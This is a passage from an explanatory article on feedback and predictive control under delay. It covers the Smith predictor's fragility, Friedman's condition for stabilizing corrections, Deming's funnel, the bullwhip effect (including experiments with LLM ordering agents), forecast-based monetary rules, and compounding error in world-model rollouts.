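| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.67 |
| 1.9 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.95 to 1.53 |

At a gain of 1 or less, prediction makes the tank safer because the predictive rule tolerates every plant that the reactive rule tolerates, and some stronger ones. Prediction also permits stronger action, but above a gain of 1 the lower limit on plant strength starts to rise, so the model must be more accurate. At a gain of 1.9, the system becomes unstable if the plant responds only about 5% more weakly than the model predicts.

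The next table follows the level for eight hours, starting 10 cm too high with nothing in the channel.

| Hour | *k* = 1.9, *b* = 1 | *k* = 1.9, *b* = 0.5 | *k* = 1, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | −9.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | −7.3 | −7.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −5.9 | −21.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 33.8 | 1.3 |
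| 8 | −4.8 | −50.6 | 0.6 |

In the unstable case (middle column), the controller first orders a drop of 19 cm. An hour later it predicts that this will take the level to −9 cm, so it orders a rise of 17.1 cm. But the plant responds half as strongly as it does in the model, so the first order lowers the water by only 9.5 cm. At hour 2 the level is nearly on target, but the controller still expects the full 17.1 cm rise, so it predicts a level of 17.6 cm and orders a drop of 33.4 cm.

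By now, each order is mostly a response to earlier orders. The rule contains the term −*k*·*u*(*t*−1), so if the plant didn't respond at all, each order would be about 1.9 times as large as the one before, in the opposite direction. The orders stay bounded only if the plant responds nearly as strongly as predicted. A weakly responding plant is therefore dangerous here, although it is the safe case for the reactive rule.

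There is a close link with feedforward. With *k* = 1, the predictive rule multiplies the deviation by 1 − *b* every two hours, and 1 − *b* is the model's relative error. Feedforward leaves that share of a disturbance once, whereas the predictive rule applies it again and again. Both have the same 100% limit at this gain, but beyond it feedforward makes a larger error and the predictive rule makes one that keeps growing. (A loop can also be stable and still vary more because of its corrections, which is a separate problem.)

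There is no reason to choose a gain above 1 for this tank, because a gain of 1 already removes the deviation as fast as the delay allows. Designers are more tempted to raise the gain when the controller adjusts the plant continuously. If the model is perfect, raising the gain can then keep making the response faster, with no obvious point at which to stop.

### The Smith predictor

In an example from MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, a standard feedback controller takes about 600 seconds to settle a process with a long delay. Raising the controller's gain speeds up the response but soon makes the system unstable.

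In 1957 the engineer O. J. M. Smith proposed a remedy that engineers now call the Smith predictor. The controller runs two versions of a plant model, one with the delay and one without, and calculates

corrected reading = measured output − output of delayed model + output of undelayed model.

If the model is right, the first two terms cancel, leaving the output the plant will have once the actions taken so far have had time to work. An engineer can then tune the controller as though there were no delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) sets out the algebra. A correct model removes the delay from the part of the equation that determines stability, although the plant still responds late. The predictive rule for the tank is a small Smith predictor, because its two models would differ by exactly the order still in the channel. Model predictive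 control depends on its model in a similar way.

The cancellation depends on the assumed delay being right. Engineers usually check a feedback loop's gain margin and phase margin, which measure how much the gain and the phase lag can each increase before the loop becomes unstable. Z. J. Palmor showed in 1980 that a Smith predictor with a very high gain can have good margins on both and still become unstable after an arbitrarily small change in the delay. Grimholt and Skogestad, in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, warn that an engineer who relies on these two checks can easily end up with such a controller.

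Mirkin analyses a plant that accumulates its input as the tank does, but continuously. However high the gain, the gain margin stays above 2 and the phase margin above 60°, which he calls respectable. But as the gain rises, the tolerated delay error falls unevenly towards zero. When the gain multiplied by the delay is just under 3, the loop tolerates an increase in the delay of 1.4 times its assumed value. Raising the gain by about 0.01% cuts the tolerated increase to 0.67 times the assumed value.

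An error in the assumed delay can make the system unstable because of its effect on fast oscillations. Suppose the output oscillates with a period of 20 minutes and the assumed delay is off by 10 minutes. The delayed model's output is then half a cycle out of step, so subtracting it doubles the oscillation instead of cancelling it. If the period is ten hours, the same error leaves only about a tenth of the oscillation. A low-gain controller hardly responds to the fast oscillation, but a high-gain controller does and can keep it going.

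Wafi derives a limit on the delay error below which a linear loop is certain to stay stable. For the house with the heated floor, which has a time constant of eight hours and a delay of two, the limit is eight hours divided by *L* if the controller inside the predictor acts in proportion to the deviation. With *L* = 7, the room would respond with a time constant of one hour once the delay had passed, and the assumed delay could be wrong by 1.1 hours. With *L* = 47, the time constant would be ten minutes, and the guaranteed tolerance would also be about ten minutes. The formula is cautious, and a real loop might survive a larger error, but ten minutes is a small margin for heat carried by water because the delay changes whenever the flow does.

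A predictive controller can be unstable with one error in its assumed delay and stable with a larger one. Grimholt and Skogestad tuned a Smith predictor tightly for a process with a delay of 1 and a time constant of 1. The system was unstable when the true delay was 0.48 to 0.85 longer than assumed, stable when it was 0.85 to 1.38 longer, and unstable beyond that. It was also unstable when the true delay was 0.45 to 0.66 shorter than assumed. An ordinary industrial feedback controller becomes unstable only when the delay is too long.

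An engineer who has tested one large delay error can't assume that smaller ones are safe, but software can check the whole range. An example in *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL* (2023) covers a grid of 201 assumed delays and 451 delay errors and marks the boundary between stable and unstable combinations.

### Designs that fail after any error at all

Some designs are stable only if the assumed delay is exactly right. *On the delay sensitivity of Smith Predictors* (Michiels and Niculescu, 2003) gives a well-known example, which *Some remarks on Smith predictors* (Morarescu, Niculescu and Gu, 2006) restates with a condition called "practical stability". The simple plant in this example settles by itself, and the controller responds to the deviation and, with a gain of *d*, to its rate of change. The gain *d* can be arbitrarily large if the assumed delay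 is exactly right, but it must be below 1 if there is any error in the delay, however small.

Each fast change in the controller's output returns to it twice, once through the plant and once through the delayed model. The two returning signals have opposite signs, and each is *d*/(1 + *d*) times the size of the original. They cancel if the model's delay matches the plant's. If the delay is slightly wrong, there is always some oscillation fast enough that the two signals return half a cycle apart and add together. If *d* = 2, each signal is two-thirds the size of the original, so their sum is four-thirds and the oscillation grows with each trip around the loop.

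The claim that an error can cause instability however small it is applies to the mathematical model. The smaller the error, the faster the oscillation has to be, and no real valve or heater can follow an arbitrarily fast one. Designers can also filter out fast oscillations. Krstic's *Lyapunov Tools for Predictor Feedbacks for Delay Systems* studies both predictive control with an added low-pass filter, which weakens fast changes, and the problem of a wrong delay. The example is therefore better evidence of how such a design fails than of how small an error would destroy a real machine.

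A model can get the plant's stiffness wrong as well as the delay. In *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, Hajdu and Insperger (2014) simulated a plant that oscillates forever if left alone, like a pendulum without friction. Even the slightest overestimate of the plant's stiffness made most controller settings unstable, and only very low gains remained safe. A slight underestimate did not have this effect. Adding a little friction to the plant removed this extreme sensitivity, but the range of safe settings still shrank drastically as the overestimate rose from 10% to 12%.

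That result makes it hard to give a single figure for how accurate a model has to be, because the required accuracy depends on the plant's damping, the direction of the error and the controller's gain. The tank at a gain of 1 tolerates errors of up to 100%, so the same 12% error would be harmless there.

### The price of a safety margin

The usual remedy is to lower the gain, which lets the system tolerate a larger increase in the delay. In Mirkin's example, the tolerated increase grows without limit as the gain approaches zero. In the heated-floor house, lowering *L* from 47 to 7 raises the guaranteed tolerance from ten minutes to more than an hour. But the room then takes about six times as long to respond once the delay has passed, even though the predictor was chosen for speed.

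Grimholt and Skogestad think the remaining benefit isn't worth having, and they recommend that engineers "forget the Smith predictor". They compared controllers that were equally robust by a standard measure, which doesn't include delay errors, and added up how far the process strayed under each one after a disturbance. Compared with a basic feedback controller, the Smith predictor did 11% better for a process that is purely a delay. When the time constant equalled the delay, it did 23% better, but a feedback controller that also used the rate of change did 27% better. When the time constant was 20 times the delay, the Smith predictor did 8% worse than the basic controller, while the one that used the rate of change did 35% better.

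Acting on the rate of change is also a crude forecast, because it extends the present trend a short way ahead. The comparison therefore isn't quite between prediction and no prediction. But this forecast needs no model of the plant and no assumed delay, so less of it can be wrong.

Mirkin is convinced that delay compensation is the natural way to control a delayed plant and that the mistake is overly aggressive tuning. He argues that designers are tempted to tune this way because a common measure of a loop's speed ignores the delay, so it doesn't show when they are demanding too fast a response. He suggests a stricter measure that also accounts for how late the response is. The two sides disagree about whether to keep the predictor, but both accept that a high gain makes it fragile. Grimholt and Skogestad's numbers are persuasive for the simple processes they studied, most of which changed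 slowly enough for a trend to be useful. They are weaker evidence about complicated plants, where extending a trend may be a poor forecast.

A designer might be able to keep the speed by measuring the delay more accurately. Wafi shows that a program can recover the true delay from recorded data if its model is otherwise right, its first guess is close enough and the recorded input varied enough to tell neighbouring delays apart. This doesn't prove that a controller would stay stable if it updated its estimate while running, because the estimate would then affect the actions that produce the next data.

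Learning the controller doesn't remove the problem either. Wafi trained a controller on a simulated process without delay, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. On its own, the controller worked for delays of up to about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. Combined with a Smith predictor, it also performed well in simulations of a plant that was unstable by itself. Wafi cautions that these runs lasted a limited time and do not guarantee stability. An instability that grows slowly can look like good control until the test ends, and Mirkin shows that with an accurate model the original Smith predictor can't stabilize most unstable plants, whatever controller is inside it.

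## When does correcting on a forecast add variation instead of removing it?

Even when a controller keeps a system stable, with deviations staying within bounds, a badly matched correction can make those bounds wider than they would be without correction. This is a form of overcontrol, which means correcting so much or so often that deviations grow.

Economists encountered this problem in public policy. A government that spends more in a slump and less in a boom to offset those swings has to forecast them, because its measures take months to work. Friedman (1966), in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, a chapter first published in 1953, analysed when such a policy steadies the economy and when it adds to the swings. Bordo and Schwartz (1983), in *The Importance of Stable Money*, explained that the policy has to match the disturbance in both timing and size, or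 it will do too little and may even destabilize the economy.

### Friedman's condition

Let *X* be the deviation that would occur without any correction, and *U* the change that the correction adds, so that the actual deviation is *X* + *U*. Let σX and σU be their standard deviations and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the actual deviation is

σX² + σU² + 2ρ·σX·σU.

This is smaller than σX² only if

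ρ < −σU / (2σX).

The correction always adds its own variance, σU², so even one that pushes the right way on average reduces the total variance only if its correlation with the disturbance, ρ, is negative enough to outweigh that addition. The best correction has the size σU = |ρ|·σX and leaves a variance of (1 − ρ²)·σX². The table shows how corrections of different sizes change the variance, where a full-size correction varies as much as the disturbance.

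| Strength of correlation, \|ρ\| | Full size | Half size | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −80% | −65% | −81% |
| 0.7 | −40% | −45% | −49% |
| 0.5 | 0% | −25% | −25% |
| 0.3 | +40% | −5% | −9% |
| 0 | +100% | +25% | 0% |

Delay is one reason for a weak correlation. Suppose 80% of each month's deviation carries over into the next month, and new random disturbances are added each month. Deviations *m* months apart then have a correlation of 0.8 to the power *m*. If a government corrects for the full deviation each month and its measures take effect a month later, they remove 60% of the variance. With a three-month delay they remove about 2%, and with a six-month delay they add 48%. These figures are optimistic because they assume the government knows what the deviation would have been without its earlier measures.

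Friedman argued that the delays in monetary policy were long and variable. The authorities take time to respond to a disturbance, and their response takes more time to affect the economy. He wanted a law requiring the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to increase the quantity of money at a steady rate, whatever the state of the economy.

The evidence that Bordo and Schwartz review is mixed. Friedman found that a steady rule would have done better than actual policy between the world wars. Most studies of the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s found the opposite. Argy found in 1979 that a steady rule would have made growth much less variable in nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. Kochin, who followed Friedman's procedure, concluded in 1980 that US policy had been destabilizing for much of the postwar period. All the comparisons with a steady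 rule depend on simulating an economy under a policy it never had.

*Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* argues that Friedman's formal analysis was his most important contribution to this subject, although he later played it down in favour of looser empirical arguments. The formal version is more useful outside economics because delay is only one of many reasons a correction may be badly matched to a disturbance.

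The algebra also shows how much a forecast should vary. If an agent forecasts the average outcome in situations like the present one, and that forecast has a correlation of 0.3 with the actual outcome, the forecast will vary only 0.3 times as much as the outcome, and cancelling the forecast in full is the best correction. Full cancellation can add variation when the forecast varies as much as the outcome, as it does when the agent assumes the latest reading will repeat.

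### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a marble to demonstrate what happens if someone acts on that assumption. As the Deming Institute describes it, a person drops the marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper and tries to get it to stop as close as possible to a target. The marble rolls a little each time, so it usually misses. One strategy is to leave the funnel aimed at the target. Another is to compensate for each miss. If the marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, the person moves the funnel 3 cm to the left of its last position.

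Let *e*₁ be the marble's random roll on one drop and *e*₂ its roll on the next. If the funnel stands at *f*, the marble stops at *f* + *e*₁. Moving the funnel back by that amount puts it at −*e*₁, so the next miss is *e*₂ − *e*₁. The two rolls are independent, so the variance is twice what it would be if the funnel stayed put. The bottom row of the table shows this case, a full-size correction with no correlation.

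Quality America, a quality-management website, lists two further rules from Deming. In one, a person sets the funnel over the spot where the marble last stopped, so each roll adds to all the earlier ones. After 100 drops the variance is 100 times as large as after one, and the marble typically lands ten times as far from the target. In the other, the person sets the funnel on the opposite side of the target, as far away as the marble last stopped. The variance grows just as fast, but the misses tend to alternate sides. Under both rules the variance grows without limit, unlike under simple compensation.

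Deming called such adjustments "tampering" when people make them without first studying why the process varies. Macgregor (1990) objects in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that funnel-like situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has given excellent results for decades.

Both can be right, because disturbances in a refinery or a chemical plant often persist. If successive misses have a correlation of *r* when the funnel is left alone, compensating fully for each one multiplies the variance by 2(1 − *r*). The variance doubles when *r* is 0, stays the same when *r* is 0.5 and falls by 80% when *r* is 0.9. Smaller adjustments also do much less harm. Moving the funnel by a fifth of each miss adds only 11% to the variance when the misses are random, and it would gradually re-centre the funnel if somebody had knocked it out of place.

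### The bullwhip effect

Companies that order stock can amplify random variation in a similar way. A shop that sells a few more crates than usual may raise its forecast and order more than it sold. Its wholesaler sees a larger rise than the shop did and does the same. Orders therefore tend to vary more the further a company is from the customer, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, analysed a chain with one retailer and one manufacturer. Suppose the retailer forecasts demand by averaging the last *p* periods. Goods arrive *L* periods after the retailer orders them, so in every period it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to *L* times the forecast plus a fixed reserve. If demand in one period is unrelated to demand in the next, then

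(variance of orders) / (variance of demand) = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

With *L* = 4 and *p* = 10, the ratio is 2.12. To see why, suppose the retailer sells one extra crate. It replaces the crate, but the sale also raises the ten-period average by a tenth, which raises the target stock by 0.4 crates, so it orders 1.4 crates. Ten periods later the sale drops out of the average, and the retailer orders 0.4 crates fewer. The variances of these two effects are 1.4² and 0.4², which add up to 2.12. (The algebra allows negative orders, meaning that the retailer can send goods back.)

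Customers' average demand never changed in this example, but the retailer's forecast treated part of each random rise as lasting. If the manufacturer applies the same rule to the orders it receives, its orders have 5.1 times the variance of customer demand, and a third company's have 13.5 times. Averaging over 40 periods would reduce the retailer's ratio to 1.22, but the forecast would then take 40 periods to fully reflect a lasting change in demand.

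People amplify swings in demand even without this kind of forecast. The usual test is the beer game, in which each player runs one company in a four-company supply chain. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reviews the classic experiments. Sterman found in 1989 that players ignored much of the stock they had ordered but not yet received, so they kept ordering to fill a gap that was about to close. The reactive rule for the water tank had the same flaw, since it ignored the flow still in the channel. Croson and Donohue later told players how demand would vary and removed the other usual causes, such as price changes, but the players still amplified the swings.

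### AI agents with a storm warning

Joo and colleagues added a storm forecast to the beer game and had large language models place the orders. The supply chain ran from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a retailer. Customers bought an average of four units a day. On day 11, all four companies were warned of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port. On day 15, an update either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Any closure began on day 17 and lasted three days. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer could build up stock in time only by ordering on day 11 or 12.

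The first simulations used a simple ordering formula to measure how the strength of the response affected costs. A closure would leave the importer about 12 units short, so a warning of a 50% chance of closure implies an expected shortage of 6. Over 1,000 runs, adding half the expected shortage to the importer's target stock saved 6.3 cost units per run. Adding all of it saved nothing, partly because the factory couldn't fill the extra orders right away, and adding four times as much raised costs by 110.9. When all four companies added the full expected shortage to their targets, the chain's costs rose by 62.8, because the wholesaler and the retailer drew stock from the importer just before the importer needed it.

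Four models then ran the chain on ten demand paths, with one model controlling all four companies in each run. The table shows how they responded to the update that the storm was heading for the port, and how much the warning system raised average cost over all outcomes.

| Model | Extra orders, as a multiple of the full-buffer formula's | Share of extra orders placed on days 11 and 12 | Rise in average cost |
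|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 51% | 17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 45% | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 38% | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 27% | 169.4 |

The rise was statistically significant only for Opus and Sonnet, whose chains paid more on all ten paths. False alarms, in which the port stayed open, caused between 44% and 90% of each model's loss. But even when the port closed, none of the four chains gained on average.

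The size of the extra orders doesn't fully explain these losses. Opus ordered the most extra stock, yet Sonnet lost far more. Formula-based buffers lost only 23 to 37 units while producing as many extra orders as Sonnet. Sonnet placed most of its extra orders too late to pass through the port and kept ordering heavily during the closure. It also took little account of stock already on its way. Its corrections therefore failed Friedman's requirement on timing as well as the one on size. The experiment tested only four models, all at a low reasoning setting and with one wording of the instructions, so it is better evidence of how a warning can backfire than of how often it will.

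It is less clear whether language models amplify variation in ordinary demand. In Joo and colleagues' runs without a typhoon, every company's orders varied less than customer demand did. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested three smaller models in a different game and found that the retailer's orders had 7 to 25 times the variance of demand, largely because the models ordered nothing for a while and then a lot at once. But when Amar reran some games with identical settings, the variance ratios further up the chain changed by up to a factor of 17, so three demand sequences are too few to say much about any one model.

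That inconsistency itself adds variation. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the beer game 30 times with the same customer demand. Their best configuration cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams, but orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew over time and with distance from the customer. Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers didn't help, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering policy and were not just making random slips. Capping each company's budget, which limits the size of any correction, lowered costs by 25% to 41% for three of the models.

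### How far ahead should a central bank look?

Friedman's argument about delays can also support forecasting. If a change in interest rates takes a year or more to affect prices, a central bank might do better to respond to the inflation it expects by then. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested this in five models of the US economy, four of them fitted to postwar data. They scored each interest-rate rule by the variance of inflation plus a weighted variance of the output gap (how far production is from what the economy can sustain), and they limited how much interest rates could fluctuate.

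The best forecast horizon was never longer than four quarters. Even with the best horizon, forecasting improved the score by at most 20% over a simple rule that used only current readings, and by at most 5% in three of the models.

Rules that responded to forecast inflation 16 quarters ahead, and not to the output gap, failed at almost every setting in four of the five models. The cause was indeterminacy rather than overshooting. Under an indeterminate rule, more than one future path of the economy is consistent with what people expect. Suppose inflation jumps for no reason, and everyone expects it to be back on target in four years. The four-year forecast is then on target, so the central bank has no reason to act against the jump. Inflation and output can therefore swing without any cause in the economy itself. The fifth model avoided this problem because its inflation is so persistent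 that a jump today still shows up in the forecast four years ahead.

Levin and colleagues also describe rules that use an eight-quarter inflation forecast as markedly less robust, but their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. They tuned rules in each of the four fitted models and tested them in the fifth, theoretical one. Eight-quarter rules that also used the current output gap all failed when the policymaker cared only about inflation. When the policymaker also cared about output, 11 of 12 worked about as well as the four-quarter rules. Forecasting the output gap was riskier. Rules that used four-quarter forecasts of both inflation and the output gap failed in all 12 cases where the policymaker cared about output too.

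These failures depend on assuming that people form rational expectations, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that indeterminacy might not arise if people learned in some other way. They recommend a cautious rule in which the central bank starts each quarter from last quarter's interest rate and adds 0.4 points for every point by which next year's forecast inflation exceeds the target, and another 0.4 for every point of the current output gap. For a policymaker who gives output a weight of a third or one, this rule came within 20% of the best simple current-data rule in every model. A policymaker who cared only about inflation would do badly with it, and they note that a rule without a forecast can be robust too.

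### Matching the correction to the forecast's skill

Friedman's algebra implies that an agent should make smaller corrections as forecast skill falls. If a forecast varies as much as the outcome and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, the agent should cancel half of the predicted deviation. In the example where 80% of a deviation carries over each month, the agent should cancel about half of the current deviation when using measures that take three months to work, and about a quarter when using measures that take six.

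But an agent often doesn't know how good its forecasts are. If the true correlation is 0.3, an estimate from twenty past forecasts could easily fall anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. An agent that assumed 0.7 would increase the variance by 7%, while one that assumed 0.1 would still remove 5% of it. Any correction smaller than twice the best size helps, so it is safer to underestimate skill than to overestimate it. This reasoning fails if the forecast tends to point the wrong way, because then even the smallest correction adds variance.

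The rule also treats a miss in either direction as equally bad. When Joo and colleagues doubled the cost of unfilled orders in their simulations with the ordering formula, the full buffer saved money instead of breaking even, although a quarter or half of the buffer was still better.

More lopsided losses can reverse part of the rule. Suppose a clinic's weekly demand for a drug has a standard deviation of 10 doses, and running one dose short is 19 times as costly as having one too many. The clinic should then accept a shortage in only 5% of weeks. If its forecast has a correlation of 0.9 with demand and the errors follow a bell curve, it needs to stock about 7 doses more than the forecast. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 16 more. As the forecast gets worse, the clinic should follow it less closely but keep a larger reserve.

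## How do prediction errors compound as an agent looks further ahead?

A robot that plans thirty movements ahead often has only a model of what one movement does. It predicts the result of the first movement, feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the result of the second, and repeats this to the end of the plan. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout. Every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, so the error grows along the rollout, which is called compounding error.

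### The standard bound

Let *e*(*k*) be the distance between the predicted state and the true one after *k* steps. The model would make some error even if it started from the true state, and ε is the largest such one-step error. It also starts from the wrong state, and *L* is the most by which it can stretch an existing difference in one step. Together these give

*e*(*k*+1) ≤ *L*·*e*(*k*) + ε.

If the rollout begins from an accurate observation, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + *L*ε after two and ε + *L*ε + *L*²ε after three. After *H* steps the sum is

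ε(*L*^*H* − 1) / (*L* − 1),

or simply *H*ε if *L* is exactly 1.

The table gives this worst case in multiples of ε. The last two columns instead give the typical error if one-step errors are independent and random with standard deviation ε, and each step multiplies existing differences by exactly *L*.

| *L* | Worst case, 10 steps | Worst case, 50 steps | Random errors, 10 steps | Random errors, 50 steps |
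|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | 5.2 | 256 |

When *L* is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10ε, however long the rollout. The house with the heated floor also has an *L* below 1. Its time constant is eight hours, so a difference in room temperature shrinks by about 12% an hour, and a model that errs by up to 0.1 °C each hour is never off by more than about 0.85 °C. The water tank has an *L* of 1 because an existing error neither grows nor shrinks. A pole balanced on its end has an *L* above 1 because a small lean soon becomes a large one.

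To reach the worst case, every one-step error has to be as large as possible and push the same way as the errors before it. A fresh observation also resets the count. If *L* is 1.1 and the agent gets a complete and accurate reading every ten steps, the error stays below 16ε even after a thousand steps. (An agent that mistakes a predicted state for an observed one gets no such reset.)

### Do errors grow exponentially in practice?

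A world model predicts how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions, and is usually learned from data. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) trained such models on simulated networks of 50 nodes and estimated *L* from each network's connections and the model's weights. When every node was linked to every other, the estimate was about 225. Over 32 steps, the bound then allows an error of roughly 10^73 times ε, but the measured error didn't grow between steps 4 and 32.

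The estimate is probably loose because it counts every connection at full strength, whereas Song and Cai's example model scales connections down in dense networks. In networks with fixed links, disturbances that the researchers injected soon died out. Some rollouts diverged, including all three on networks where a few nodes have most of the links, but the estimate there was only about 24. Song and Cai find that errors tend to grow faster where the estimate is higher, but the estimate gives little indication of how large they will get.

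Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, separated the error that each step adds from how much later steps grow or shrink it. They built a model called SALT, in which the amount that each step stretches a difference between states depends on the action but not on the current state. Its one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of a standard model, yet its plans succeeded in 92.7% of trials on average across four simulated tasks, compared with 82.7% for the standard model.

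In a block-pushing task, SALT was less accurate than the standard model for the first four steps and more accurate after that. Over twenty steps, its error grew by a factor of 6.3, compared with 12.8 for the standard model. If each step had added an equal error, the total would have grown twentyfold, so neither model came close to exponential growth over this range. Still, how a model carries errors from one step to the next can matter more than the size of the errors it adds.

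### What short rollouts give up

An early analysis of compounding error came from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy a demonstrator. Suppose the program has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and a mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations from which it never recovers. On average, it will be off course for about half a step in a 10-step run and about 37 steps in a 100-step run. While mistakes are rare, the number of steps spent off course grows roughly with the square of the run's length. Stéphane Ross and colleagues analysed this problem around 2010 and proposed asking the demonstrator for the right action in the situations that the program itself got into.

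Researchers who worked with learned models kept rollouts short. In 2019, Janner and colleagues started many brief rollouts from states the agent had actually visited. *World Models* (2026), a survey, credits this design with preventing errors from accumulating over long horizons.

Short rollouts can fail even when the predictions are perfect. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that controlled a simulated robot arm by imagining five steps of each candidate plan and choosing the one that came closest to the target. When the planner used the simulator itself as its model, which made its predictions perfect, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%, so better predictions would hardly have helped. A good plan may begin with a detour, such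 as moving the gripper into position, and a five-step rollout can end before the plan starts to approach the target.

Longer rollouts helped despite their larger errors. One model trained on five-step sequences could still rank an expert's actions above the alternatives in a thirty-step rollout. The table gives the share of complete tasks that succeeded.

| Rollout length | Planning only from predicted states | Planning again after each observation |
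|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

The thirty-step planner used six times as much computation for its rollouts. With equal computation, it reached 47% when it could observe, still well above 30%. Observations helped more when the planner looked far enough ahead to reach the goal. The best result, 76%, came from five-step rollouts towards a series of nearby targets. However, Alrasheed and colleagues took those targets from an expert's run of the same task, which an agent would not normally have.

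Other experiments give different results on how far ahead an agent can usefully predict. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that trained on rollouts of one-step models did clearly worse as the rollouts lengthened from one step to five. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a robot-control model built to limit compounding errors: longer rollouts produced better policies throughout the range tested. By step 100, a rival model's predictions in the same paper were badly corrupted in all three sequences from one benchmark. The useful horizon seems to depend on the model and task, so a designer has to measure it.

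### Predicting the distant state directly

An agent can also avoid chaining predictions together by learning a separate function for each number of steps ahead, as *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) did. Training *H* functions takes *H* times as much computation as training one, although the total running time in the paper's experiments was always less than double.

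Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when predicting a later state directly is better than chaining one-step predictions in linear systems. Chaining is better if the agent observes the whole state and its model has the right form. The one-step model has fewer parameters to learn, so it makes better use of limited data, and its advantage grows with the horizon. If part of the state is hidden, direct prediction can have a much smaller error, and more data won't eliminate the difference.

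One of their examples has two variables. The agent gets a noisy reading of the first but never observes the second, which pushes on the first and fades slowly. The best one-step prediction multiplies the current reading by about 0.99, since the hidden push barely changes in one step. Chaining twenty such predictions multiplies the reading by about 0.8. But much of the push fades over twenty steps, so the best direct prediction is only 0.37 times the reading. A model of the heated-floor house would have a similar fault if it included the room temperature but ignored the heat already in the concrete.

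Direct prediction has also helped models that predict in text. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) compared chained and direct predictions from models with the same base, data and training method, and the direct ones were more accurate at long horizons. When the researchers planted a false fact in the starting state, chained predictions kept carrying it forward, but its effect faded when the model reasoned through the intermediate events in a single pass.

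A compromise is to keep the one-step model but train it on chains of its own predictions. In Somalwar and colleagues' analysis, this method falls between the other two in its use of data and in its error when part of the state is hidden. The results are less predictable with more complicated models. Zhang and colleagues found that such training raised SALT's average success from 84.4% to 92.7% but lowered the standard model's from 82.7% to 77.8%.

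### Choosing the plan that looks best

Planning adds a second source of error, which can appear even if every prediction is unbiased. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and its predictions of their values have independent, normally distributed errors. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is the plan it overrates most. On average, it overrates that plan by about 2.5 standard deviations of the prediction error, compared with 1.5 for 10 plans and 3.2 for 1,000.

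Real plans differ in quality, so choosing among them is still worthwhile. If the plans' true values vary as much as the prediction errors do, the plan that looks best out of 100 is actually about 1.8 standard deviations better than average. The planner predicted about 3.5, so it gets half the improvement it expected.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent overestimate its chosen plan more, because errors are larger further ahead and there are more plans to choose from. An agent with four possible actions at each step has 256 plans of four steps and over a million of ten. A fresh observation corrects the state from which the agent plans, but the agent then chooses among uncertain predictions again. Comparing fewer plans would reduce the overestimate but could miss good plans. In *IMWM* (2026), planners with perfect predictions failed because their limited search didn't find an action that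 reached the goal.

Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, compared predicted with actual progress in a simulated task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. At each step the planner compared 256 plans, each twelve steps long. With the better of two training sets, the plans it chose were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress on average but made only 1.2. Some of that gap could come from overestimating progress for all the plans, rather than from the planner choosing plans whose progress was especially overestimated.

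Pandya then used the simulator to replace different parts of the planner. The block covered 12.2 percentage points more of the target when the simulator scored the plans that the learned model had proposed. Pandya detected no gain when the simulator instead supplied the predicted states used to propose plans and the learned model still scored them. The planner's performance was therefore limited by how it scored plans, not by how it proposed them. Even the better-trained planner covered only about as much of the target as a program that imitated the demonstrations (78.4% against 78.3%), though it completed the task more often.

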